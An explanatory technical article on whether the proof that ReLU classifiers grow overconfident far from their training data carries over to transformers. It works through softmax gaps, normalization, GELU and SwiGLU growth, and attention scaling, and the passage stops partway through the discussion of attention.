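# Does the proof that ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data apply to transformers?

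## What is the claim, and how does a transformer compute its confidence?

A neural-network classifier gives each input a probability for every class in a fixed set and picks one class. In medical diagnosis or automated driving, users want those probabilities to be nearly equal when an input resembles nothing in the training data, so that a doctor or a second sensor can take over. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) treat this as a minimal requirement for any classifier. They prove that a large family of networks, those with rectified linear units (ReLUs), fails it. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number, such a network gives some class a probability close to 1.

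Most large models today are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) call it the architecture of choice in language processing, computer vision and speech in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. Transformers share matrix products and skip connections with the networks in the proof. They also contain parts that the proof does not cover, most importantly attention and normalization, so the result does not automatically apply to them.

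### From logits to confidence

For each class k the network computes a raw score, the logit zₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and changes nothing, so confidence depends only on the differences between logits, the logit gaps. With two classes, dividing above and below by exp(z₁) gives

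p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

which is the sigmoid function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. No finite gap gives exactly 1. If a network's confidence approaches 1, its gaps must be growing without bound; if something caps the gaps, the confidence has a cap as well.

That cap depends on the number of classes. When the top class leads each of K − 1 rivals by the same gap g, its probability is 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−g)). A gap of 10 gives about 0.96 with 1,000 classes, the number in the standard ImageNet benchmark of photographs. A language model treats every item in its vocabulary as a class, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 items. With that many classes, a gap of 10 gives a probability of only about 0.10, and reaching 0.99 takes a gap of about 16.8.

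Ray scaling means replacing an input x by αx and letting the positive number α grow. Geometrically, the input moves straight away from the origin. Take a linear classifier with logits Wx + b, and write w₁ and w₂ for the rows of W that belong to the first two classes. Their gap at αx is

α (w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂)

and it grows in proportion to α unless (w₁ − w₂)·x happens to be zero. Suppose the two constants b₁ and b₂ are equal and the gap at x is 1. At 10x the gap is 10, and a lukewarm 0.73 has become 0.99995 although no training example ever lay out there. The proof by Hein and colleagues brings ReLU networks back to this linear case, since far enough out on any ray the network acts as a single matrix product plus a constant.

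Softmax alone does not make a network overconfident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose units respond more weakly the farther the input is from a stored training point. Far from all the stored points, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

### One forward pass

The equations that follow describe a pre-norm transformer, in which normalization acts on the input of each sublayer. The input is a sequence of n pieces x₁, …, xₙ. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches and flatten each patch into a list of pixel values. For text, the pieces are tokens: words or word fragments from a finite vocabulary. The first step gives every piece a vector of d numbers:

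hᵢ = E xᵢ + pᵢ

Here pᵢ is a vector that encodes the position of the piece. For image patches, E is a learned matrix, so multiplying the image by α multiplies E xᵢ by α and leaves pᵢ unchanged. The Vision Transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues also puts a learned vector, the "class token", in front of the patches, and this vector does not depend on the image. For text, E xᵢ looks up a token's vector in a table. A token can't be multiplied by α, so text needs separate treatment.

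The vectors hᵢ form the residual stream. Each of the L layers adds to it twice:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Attention(Norm(h₁), …, Norm(hₙ))ᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ + MLP(Norm(hᵢ))

The attention sublayer moves information between positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines it using three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score between positions i and j is qᵢ·kⱼ / √m, where m is the length of a key. A softmax over j converts the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. (This softmax is separate from the one that produces class probabilities.) Practical models run several of these "heads" in parallel and pass the combined result through one more matrix. In most language models, a mask also restricts each position to itself and earlier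 positions.

The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. In its basic form, it computes W₂ φ(W₁y + b₁) + b₂ from a normalized vector y, where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The original transformer used ReLU for φ. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and the gpt-oss models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of y together.

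After the last layer comes the readout:

r = Norm(h)

z = W r

The vector h comes from a single position: the class token in the Vision Transformer, or the latest token in a language model that predicts the next one. W has one row per class, so the gap between two classes is (w₁ − w₂)·r, plus a constant if the readout has a bias term. All the information about the input that reaches the confidence passes through r. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues use this single matrix after fine-tuning; in pre-training they put a small MLP in its place.)

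Gupta and colleagues point out that the final residual stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP sublayers. The embedding is the only term that carries the input forward directly. The sublayers compute the other terms from vectors that have already been normalized.

The base version of the Vision Transformer has 12 layers and a stream of width 768. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and a width of 2,880, with a normalization before every attention and MLP sublayer. Its readout matrix holds about 579 million numbers. Each MLP sublayer is a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing function sends each token to 4 of 128 parallel MLPs.

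Other current language models closely follow this layout. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the "Llama-style" design, named after Meta's model family, as pre-norm layers followed by a final normalization and a linear readout. This design encodes position with rotary embeddings, which act inside attention, so the term pᵢ drops out of the first equation. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), the reference code of Qwen3 differs from Llama's by adding a normalization inside attention, and Mistral's by using a mask that limits how far back a token can attend. Gemma's code uses a different gate in the MLP, rescales the embeddings and writes the normalization weights differently. These differences don't change the order of the steps above.

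Some recent flagship models change the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens it into several parallel streams and mixes them with constrained matrices. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), sublayers in Kimi K3 draw on a weighted selection from at most nine stored vectors. One variant in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) merges the normalization before each sublayer into a gated read of a wider stream. A result about the plain layout needs rechecking before anyone applies it to these models.

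### What normalization computes

Norm in the equations above stands for one of two functions. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one. For a vector v with d entries,

LayerNorm(v) = γ ⊙ (v − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d entries, γ is a learned gain, β is a learned shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the centring and the shift:

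RMSNorm(v) = γ ⊙ v / √((1/d) Σᵢ vᵢ² + ε)

The small positive constant ε prevents division by zero. The original papers leave it out of their main formulas, but *LEMON* (2023) includes it under the square root in both definitions. A typical value for LayerNorm is 10⁻⁵, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). PyTorch's *RMSNorm* also places ε under the square root and by default sets it to the rounding precision of the number format, about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers.

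For v = (3, 1, −1, −3), with the gain at 1, the shift at 0 and ε ignored, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is √5, so both functions return roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). The vector (3000, 1000, −1000, −3000) gives the same result, because the factor of 1,000 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The output has length 2, which is √d for d = 4. Gupta and colleagues show that LayerNorm's output has length √d for every input, before the gain and shift are applied. The constant ε matters only for very small vectors. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the output for a vector whose root mean square is about 0.003 is shorter by a factor of 1.4.

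This cancellation is the main reason to doubt that the ReLU result carries over, since the readout multiplies a vector of limited length. But a transformer's output can still depend on the scale of its input, because the cancellation requires the whole vector inside Norm to grow by the factor α. Multiplying an image by α leaves the position vectors and the class token unchanged, so the residual stream changes direction as well as length.

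When the entries of v average zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only by the shift β. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and found that the entries average close to zero, even before normalization, in every model except GPT-2 XL. The choice between the two therefore matters little for ordinary text, but the test did not cover very strange inputs, which may produce vectors whose entries do not average close to zero. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most open language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, while classical vision transformers keep LayerNorm.

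Post-norm transformers, including the original one, normalize after each addition instead:

hᵢ ← Norm(hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hₙ)ᵢ)

hᵢ ← Norm(hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ))

A post-norm model rescales the residual stream to a standard size twice per layer. In a pre-norm model the stream stays unnormalized from the embedding to the end of the last layer, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that it can grow with depth. Pre-norm models therefore need a separate final normalization, which *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) says is there "to control the magnitude of final outputs". A post-norm model's last layer already ends with a normalization, so the readout receives a normalized vector in both designs.

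Pre-norm became more common than post-norm because it is easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a post-norm model translating German into English scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training, and 8.45 when it did not. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without the gradual start. A newer arrangement, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls Peri-LN, normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer.

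### Conditions, conclusion and overconfidence

To ask whether the ReLU argument "applies" to transformers is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

The proof covers a transformer only if the transformer meets the theorem's conditions. The network must be piecewise affine, which means that finitely many regions cover the input space, and on each region the network multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. No region's matrix may have two identical rows. A transformer that breaks these conditions may still be overconfident far from its training data. For example, a classifier with a single input number t and the logits t³ and 0 is not piecewise affine, because no finite set of straight pieces reproduces a cubic curve. But the gap between its logits grows without bound as t moves away from 0 in either direction, so its confidence tends to 1.

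Whether confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, as the theorem concludes, is a separate question. This conclusion is about a limit, so it presupposes inputs that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues note that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. For a particular network, the conclusion could be true but harmless if confidence rose only at brightness levels that no image file can store.

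A separate, practical question is whether the model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs for any reason. A two-class model whose gap could never exceed 10 would escape the theorem's conclusion, since its confidence could not rise above about 0.99995, but a doctor relying on it would be no safer. Training can also leave a network with large gaps on strange inputs of ordinary size. Hein and colleagues cite earlier reports of confident predictions on artificial "fooling" images, on pictures from unrelated datasets and in a medical diagnosis task. Those findings came from running the networks and recording their outputs. Answering the question for transformers also requires measurement, whether or not the proof applies to them.

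## How does the proof for ReLU networks work, and what does it assume?

Hein and colleagues divide the input space into regions on which the network is affine (a matrix product plus a constant). They show that every ray from the origin eventually stays inside one region, then work out how softmax behaves as the input grows along that ray. The proof doesn't use the training data. "Far away" means far from the origin, and the result holds for any weights that meet one mild condition, however they were obtained.

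### A patchwork of affine functions

For any particular input, a ReLU multiplies the number it receives by 1 if that number is positive and by 0 otherwise. Take a network with two hidden layers and put these ones and zeros on the diagonals of two matrices, D₁ and D₂. The logits are

f(x) = W₃ D₂ (W₂ D₁ (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Vx + a, where

V = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

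a = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ b₁ + W₃ D₂ b₂ + b₃

V has one row per class. V and a depend on x only through the pattern of units that are on and off, so they stay the same until x moves far enough to switch a unit. The inputs that share a pattern form a region. Each hidden unit restricts the region by one linear inequality, so the region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

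A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Real networks have far fewer than 2^N, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reports that deep networks with random initial weights do not, on average, come close to the theoretical maximum. The proof does not depend on how many regions there are, because it requires only that the number be finite.

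Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are linear maps, so Hein and colleagues can include them without changing the argument. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of 0, only changes some entries of D₁ and D₂. Max pooling picks the largest of several numbers, so it is also affine on each of finitely many regions.

### Every ray ends in one region

Lemma 3.1 states that for every x there is a scale α beyond which αx never changes region. If the ray traced by αx kept changing region forever, it would eventually have to re-enter a region it had left, because there are only finitely many. But this is impossible, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment of the ray between any two points it contains.

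Beyond that scale the network is a single affine function along the ray:

f(αx) = αVx + a

Write v₁, v₂, … for the rows of V. The gap between classes k and l is

α (vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

Let k be the class for which vₖ·x is largest. If no other class ties with it, the gap between its logit and each other class's logit grows linearly with α, and the constants aₖ − aₗ become negligible. The probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one term in the sum for each other class. Every term shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

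A tie requires (vₖ − vₗ)·x = 0. When the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane with no volume, and there are finitely many such hyperplanes. This is why Theorem 3.1 says "almost any x" when it states that, if no region's V contains two identical rows, some class's probability tends to 1 as α grows.

### A two-class example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

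u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2)

u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

z₁ = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂

z₂ = u₁ + 0.1u₂

Start at x = (1, 2) and move outwards.

| α | u₁ | u₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Gap z₁ − z₂ | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0 | 299 | 89.7 | 29.9 | 59.8 | 1 minus about 10⁻²⁶ |

At α = 1 the network gives class 2 a slightly higher probability. The first unit switches off at α = 2, and after that the ray stays in one region, where class 1's logit exceeds class 2's by 0.6α − 0.2. The network predicts class 1 far along the ray because class 1's logit grows faster there, regardless of what the network predicted near the starting point. Confidence reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 11.8. The theorem guarantees only that some such α exists. How large α must be depends on how much faster the top logit grows than the next one.

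The same network shows how the condition on the rows can fail. Along the ray through (−1, 0), both hidden units are off once α exceeds 2. Both logits are then 0, V contains only zeros, and the confidence stays at 0.5. This happens for a quarter of all directions, because there are only two hidden units and each is off for half of the directions. With 100 units and random first-layer weights, the chance that they are all off far along a given ray is 1 in 2^100.

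Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition unless its output is constant. They add that a violation in one region would exempt only the inputs in that region, and that nobody knows how to enforce a violation during training. The proof would still hold if the identical rows belonged to classes without the highest score, since only a tie for the highest score keeps the top probability from approaching 1.

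### Growing gaps

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so growing logits don't guarantee high confidence. If the two logits are 5α + 1 and 5α, both grow without bound as α increases, but the gap stays at 1 and the confidence at 0.73. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proves that confidence approaches 1 only if the top class's gap over every other class grows without bound. A cap on any one of these gaps therefore keeps confidence away from 1.

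Temperature scaling, a popular correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a fixed number T before softmax. In the example, the gap becomes (0.6α − 0.2)/T. With T = 10, the confidence at α = 100 is still 0.997, about the same as at α = 10 without the correction. The gap still grows in proportion to α, so any fixed temperature only moves the overconfident zone outwards by roughly a factor of T. Hein and colleagues note that a reject option, which lets the classifier abstain when it is unsure, doesn't help either, because its confidence is highest on the far-away inputs.

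The same argument applies to a straight line that starts at any point u, not just the origin, and runs in a direction v. The line also ends in one region, and the gaps along it grow in proportion to the distance travelled. Rashid and colleagues tested both versions on image classifiers trained on five datasets. They multiplied random noise images by 10,000, or moved 10,000 units away from a noise image in a random direction. For each classifier, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of genuine test images passed. Between 99.4% and 100% of the far-away inputs also passed it.

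### The assumptions

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the scope of results like this one is often overstated. The results concern ReLU, and extending them to smooth activations takes separate work. The proof relies on five properties:

1. The input can be scaled without limit. The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular α.
2. The regions are finite in number. A zigzag line between −1 and 1 also consists of straight pieces, but it has infinitely many of them. A ray would keep crossing from one to the next, and a gap that followed the zigzag would never settle or grow.
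3. The network is affine on the last region. Without this, the gap could grow faster than α, level off or oscillate, and knowing that the ray has settled in a region would not tell us which.
4. The readout is unbounded. In a ReLU network nothing stands between the growing hidden units and the logits except a matrix product. If a tanh function, which keeps every number between −1 and 1, came just before that matrix, the weights would set a maximum for every gap.
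5. The rows of V differ. Otherwise two classes can share first place along a whole cone of directions, and the probability splits between them.

The questions that follow test transformers against these properties one by one.

### Images cannot grow without limit

The first property fails for ordinary images, because their pixel values cannot exceed 1. To measure how much this matters in practice, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 uniformly random noise images and searched for the smallest α ≥ 1 at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence on each. They always found one. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Training the networks to be unsure on noise images raised the median on three of the four datasets but did not remove the effect.

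These factors are small enough to matter for real images. Hein and colleagues brought the scaled images back into the permitted range by setting every value above 1 to 1. The normally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the resulting images for MNIST and on at least 99.8% for the other three datasets. With α = 8.1, this procedure sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered darker spots. It is a valid image file that belongs to no class. The theorem does not guarantee overconfidence on such images, because its proof does not cover inputs confined to a bounded range.

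### What good behaviour looks like

Theorem 3.2 puts numbers on how radial basis function networks become unsure far from their training points. These networks compute the logit of class k as

fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The sum runs over the training points xₗ. Training sets the weights cₖₗ, and γ controls how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. If r is the distance from x to the nearest training point, every exponential is at most exp(−γr²). The gap between any two classes is therefore at most A exp(−γr²), where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. This bound shrinks to zero as r grows, so the gaps do too.

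The theorem turns this into an explicit distance. With K classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

For 10 classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 6.96. At any point more than 2.64 units from all the training data, each class gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

This guarantee differs from Theorem 3.1 in more than its direction. It measures distance from the training data instead of from the origin, covers every far-away point, and gives a distance that is far enough. It also requires more than avoiding a confidence of 1, because the gaps have to shrink to zero, not just level off. Hein and colleagues call finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem.

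### Other measures of uncertainty

Confidence is only one way to measure how unsure a classifier is, and a user might hope that a more elaborate score would notice the distance. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the argument to four scores, three of which can combine the predictions of several networks:

- the largest softmax probability, which is the confidence of a single network;
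- class variance, the average amount by which the networks disagree about each class's probability;
- predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes;
- approximate mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when each network is sure of its answer but the answers differ.

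(The paper's text has the extremes of entropy the wrong way round. Ulmer's later thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), corrects this: entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely.)

The networks can be separately trained members of an ensemble or copies of one network with different units randomly dropped. Ulmer and Cinà scale one feature rather than the whole input and hold the other features fixed, as when one value in a patient's record drifts far outside the usual range. For each network, the ray again ends in one region. Their Theorem 1 shows that all four scores converge to fixed values if every network's V in its final region contains no zeros.

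Uncertainty scores can settle at a fixed value without indicating confidence. If half of an ensemble becomes certain of one class and the other half of another, the averaged prediction settles at 50–50, and both entropy and mutual information stay high, as a user would want. When several networks are combined, the theorem therefore shows that the scores stop responding to distance, which is a weaker result than overconfidence. Ulmer and Cinà accept that sufficiently diverse networks could in theory identify unfamiliar inputs, but they cite experiments in which such methods often fail to do so reliably.

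For a single network, they also prove the stronger conclusion that one class's probability tends to 1, provided that the column of V for the scaled feature has no repeated entries. This extra condition matters more than the paper suggests, because the absence of zeros in V guarantees that the logits grow, but not that the gaps between them grow. For example, if the two logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in the last region, V has no zero entries and both logits grow with x₁, but the gap between them stays at 2x₂. At x₂ = 0.5, the confidence is 0.73 however large x₁ becomes.

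The prediction in this example still responds to x₂, which also contradicts the paper's Proposition 1, that the prediction becomes insensitive to small changes in any feature. Theorem 1's conclusion about fixed values still holds, because the softmax always converges when the logits change linearly with α.

Ulmer and Cinà checked the conditions on a two-dimensional toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. V had at least one zero at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in a single outer region. The plots for a single network showed wide, open-ended areas of constant confidence, as the theorem predicts. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

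The paper leaves two gaps for future work that bear directly on transformers. The proof takes limits as inputs grow, so it does not cover categorical inputs, which cannot grow. The paper also leaves open whether the results extend to GELU, which approaches ReLU for large inputs but is not piecewise affine.

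## Do GELU, SwiGLU or softmax attention stop the growth by themselves?

A transformer without normalization consists of matrix products, skip connections, softmax attention, and a nonlinearity such as GELU or SwiGLU in each MLP sublayer. The proof by Hein and colleagues covers matrix products and skip connections. If GELU, SwiGLU or attention capped the logit gaps, the ReLU result would fail for transformers even without normalization.

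### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU (also known as Swish) both multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1:

GELU(t) = t Φ(t)

SiLU(t) = t σ(t)

GELU multiplies its input t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and SiLU multiplies t by the sigmoid σ(t). Both factors rise smoothly from 0 to 1, while ReLU's factor jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. Both functions are therefore close to ReLU when t is far from zero. GELU(3) is about 2.996 and GELU(−3) about −0.004. SiLU approaches ReLU a little more slowly, with SiLU(3) at 2.86 and SiLU(10) at 9.9995. The distance between GELU and ReLU is |t| Φ(−|t|), which peaks at 0.17 and then shrinks towards zero as |t| grows. For SiLU the peak is 0.28.

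The conclusion still holds, but it needs an argument that doesn't rely on regions. Neither curve contains a straight piece, so there is no final region on which the network is exactly affine. If we feed the network αx and divide the values at every layer by α, each bias b becomes b/α, which approaches zero as α grows, and each GELU comes within 0.17/α of a ReLU. The rescaled logits f(αx)/α therefore approach the output at x of a ReLU network with the same weight matrices and no biases.

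That output for class k, written sₖ(x), is the rate at which the class's logit grows along the ray, so the gap between the logits of classes k and l is roughly α (sₖ(x) − sₗ(x)). If one class has a higher rate than all the others, its probability tends to 1 as α grows.

The two-class network from the ReLU proof can be used to check this. Without biases, its hidden units at x = (1, 2) are 0 and 3, so its logits grow at rates of 0.9 and 0.3. The difference is 0.6, the same slope as before. Replacing ReLU with GELU changes the gap between the logits at α = 1 from −0.1 to −0.03. At α = 10, the gap is 5.8 with either function and 5.801 with SiLU.

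*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) defines a function φ as asymptotically homogeneous of degree n if φ(λt)/λⁿ approaches, as λ grows, a function that is exactly homogeneous of degree n. The paper proves that GELU and SiLU meet this definition with n = 1 and that the limit is ReLU in both cases. The definition concerns only ratios, so a function that behaves like t + √t for positive t also meets it, even though its difference from t keeps growing. Ratios are enough for the argument about confidence, because a gap that grows like 0.6α plus a term that grows more slowly than α still grows without bound.

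*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) notes that its proof that ReLU networks become affine along a ray also works for Swish and any other continuous activation that converges to ReLU. So as α grows, a GELU network's logits at the input αx approach αVx + a. V comes from the last linear region that the ray enters in the ReLU network with the same weights, but the constant a can differ between the two networks. For example, if every first-layer unit switches off, the second layer receives only its biases, which GELU and ReLU transform differently.

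For the confidence of a single network, this settles the question about GELU that Ulmer and Cinà left open. The rows of V must still differ, or more exactly, only one class can have the highest rate. Ziyin and colleagues give an example where this condition fails, though they built it for another purpose. They propose the activation x + sin²(x), which keeps oscillating but is asymptotically homogeneous of degree 1, so the logit gaps of a network built from it normally grow in proportion to α. They also show that two such units can represent a cosine exactly, because their linear parts cancel. If the logit gap were 10 cos(x), confidence would swing between 0.5 and 0.99995 forever. This requires weights that cancel the linear parts exactly, which random weights almost never do.

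Some activations, such as tanh, stop the growth. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network's output converges to a constant along every ray, because each first-layer unit approaches a fixed value, and so does the input to the later layers. The network's logit gaps therefore stay finite, and its confidence stays below 1. GELU and SiLU don't level off for positive inputs, so they don't provide this guarantee.

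### SwiGLU

SwiGLU comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), by Noam Shazeer. The MLP sublayer computes two linear projections of its input y, passes one through SiLU and multiplies them entry by entry:

MLP(y) = W₂ (SiLU(W_g y) ⊙ W_u y)

In SwiGLU, the gate is the projection inside SiLU. Shazeer leaves out the biases, so both projections scale in proportion to α. When the gate is large and positive, SiLU returns it almost unchanged, and the unit's output is the product of two numbers that both grow like α. When the gate is negative, SiLU's output shrinks exponentially, faster than the other projection grows. For example, if the gate is −1 and the other projection is 1 at α = 1, the unit's output is −0.27 at α = 1 and −0.0045 at α = 10.

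Dividing by α² instead of α gives the limit of the whole sublayer:

MLP(αy) / α² → W₂ (ReLU(W_g y) ⊙ W_u y)

This limit is the ReGLU variant in Shazeer's paper, and it is exactly homogeneous of degree 2. If the readout follows directly, the gap between two classes grows like α² times the difference between two quadratic functions of y. The top class must still have no ties far along a ray. Among directions that open the same gates, two quadratics are either equal everywhere or equal only on a set of zero volume. So a close counterpart to the condition on V is that no two classes share the same quadratic.

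Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), who train language models with 8-bit numbers at Ant Group, blame SwiGLU's quadratic growth for extreme values and sudden jumps in the training loss (*PowLU*). *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds that a unit's gate weights and the weights of its other projection increasingly point in the same direction during training. This makes the quadratic growth stronger. If the two weight vectors have length 1 and are at an angle θ, the product of their outputs for an input of length 1 is at most (1 + cos θ)/2, which is 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

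Jiang and colleagues propose PowLU as a remedy. It replaces the gate function for positive inputs with t^(m/(√t + 1)) σ(t), with m = 3 in their experiments. The exponent shrinks as t grows, so the gate tends to 1 and the unit's output becomes roughly linear. A 7.9-billion-parameter model with PowLU scored higher than one with SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. PowLU still has no upper limit, so a network that uses it grows linearly, as a GELU network does.

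*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) introduces a more radical change, MemGLU, whose gate c tanh(t)/cosh(t) peaks at t ≈ 0.88 and then falls back toward zero. The table compares one unit's output when every projection equals α, with c = 1.

| α | GELU | SwiGLU | PowLU | MemGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 | 0.0009 |
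| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 351 | about 10⁻⁴¹ |

Ge and colleagues trained small language models from scratch with MemGLU and with SwiGLU, using three random seeds per size. After they matched the typical size of the two gates' outputs at the start of training, MemGLU's validation loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. At these sizes, a transformer does not need a gate that grows without limit. It is unknown whether this holds for models thousands of times larger.

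The growing part of the gate matters to a model that has trained with it. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, the largest 5% of gate inputs, those above 0.88, produced 51% of the squared gate output. When Ge and colleagues removed this positive tail after training, the loss rose by 0.96 from 3.55. Capping the tail instead raised the loss by 0.12. It would be better to train a model with a bounded gate from the start than to bound the gate afterwards.

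Even a bounded gate does not bound a transformer's logits. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant called SwiGLU-Clip, which clamps the linear projection and caps the gate, so each unit's output is bounded. This would bound every gap between logits in a plain stack of layers, but in a transformer a skip connection carries the residual stream around each MLP sublayer. The embedding E x still grows linearly with α, and without normalization it reaches the readout unchanged. The same holds for MemGLU, even though its contribution shrinks to zero as α grows.

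### How the degrees compound

Stacking GELU layers keeps the growth linear, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. Each SwiGLU layer squares the growth of its input. If the stream grows like α² after one unnormalized layer, it grows like α⁴ after two and α⁸ after three, so the degree is 2^L after L layers. Skip connections don't change this, because the highest power outgrows the others.

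Suppose that two classes have a gap of 0.1 at α = 1 and that only the highest power of α matters, so the gap is 0.1αⁿ, where n is the degree. Confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of 6.9, which is 69 times as large, so α must reach 69^(1/n).

| Unnormalized SwiGLU layers | Degree | α needed for 99.9% confidence | Effect of doubling α on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GELU at any depth) | 1 | 69 | × 2 |
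| 1 | 2 | 8.3 | × 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | × 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7 | × 256 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.001 | × about 10^1233 |

Nobody would run such a network, because the factor of 10^1233 in the last row is far beyond what a computer's ordinary number formats can hold. But the direction of the effect is clear. The ReLU proof shows that some large α produces near-certainty, and SwiGLU brings that α closer to 1.

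Ziomek and colleagues find the same compounding rule for trained networks. They study the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how training on one input changes the output on another and, in very wide networks, determines the trained function. For a fully connected network with L layers, no normalization and an activation of degree n, they show that the kernel grows with degree n^L as one of its two inputs grows. They conclude that for at least one training set, the trained network's output, averaged over random starting weights, is unbounded, so training to convergence need not remove the growth. The theorem guarantees only one such training set, and it covers only activations that act on one number at a time, such as squared ReLU (n = 2), which excludes SwiGLU.

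### Attention when the whole sequence grows

Softmax attention looks like a better candidate for stopping the growth, because its weights are positive and sum to 1. Leave out the biases and position vectors for a moment and multiply the vectors at all positions by α. Each query and each key grows by the factor α, so each score grows by α²:

(αqᵢ)·(αkⱼ) / √m = α² qᵢ·kⱼ / √m

The differences between scores grow by the same factor. As they grow, the softmax inside attention puts nearly all its weight on the top-scoring position, just as the softmax over classes in the ReLU theorem puts nearly all its probability on one class. The formula that gives a class's confidence from its lead over its rivals also gives the minimum weight of the top-scoring position, as Naim, Bolte and Asher explain in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2026). With 1,000 positions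 and a lead of 0.1 at α = 1, the minimum weight is about 0.001. At α = 10, the lead is 10 and the minimum weight is 0.96.

Once attention has settled on position j, its output is αvⱼ, which grows with α because the softmax is applied to the attention scores and not to the values. The attention weights keep the output no longer than the longest value vector, but that vector's length also grows with α.

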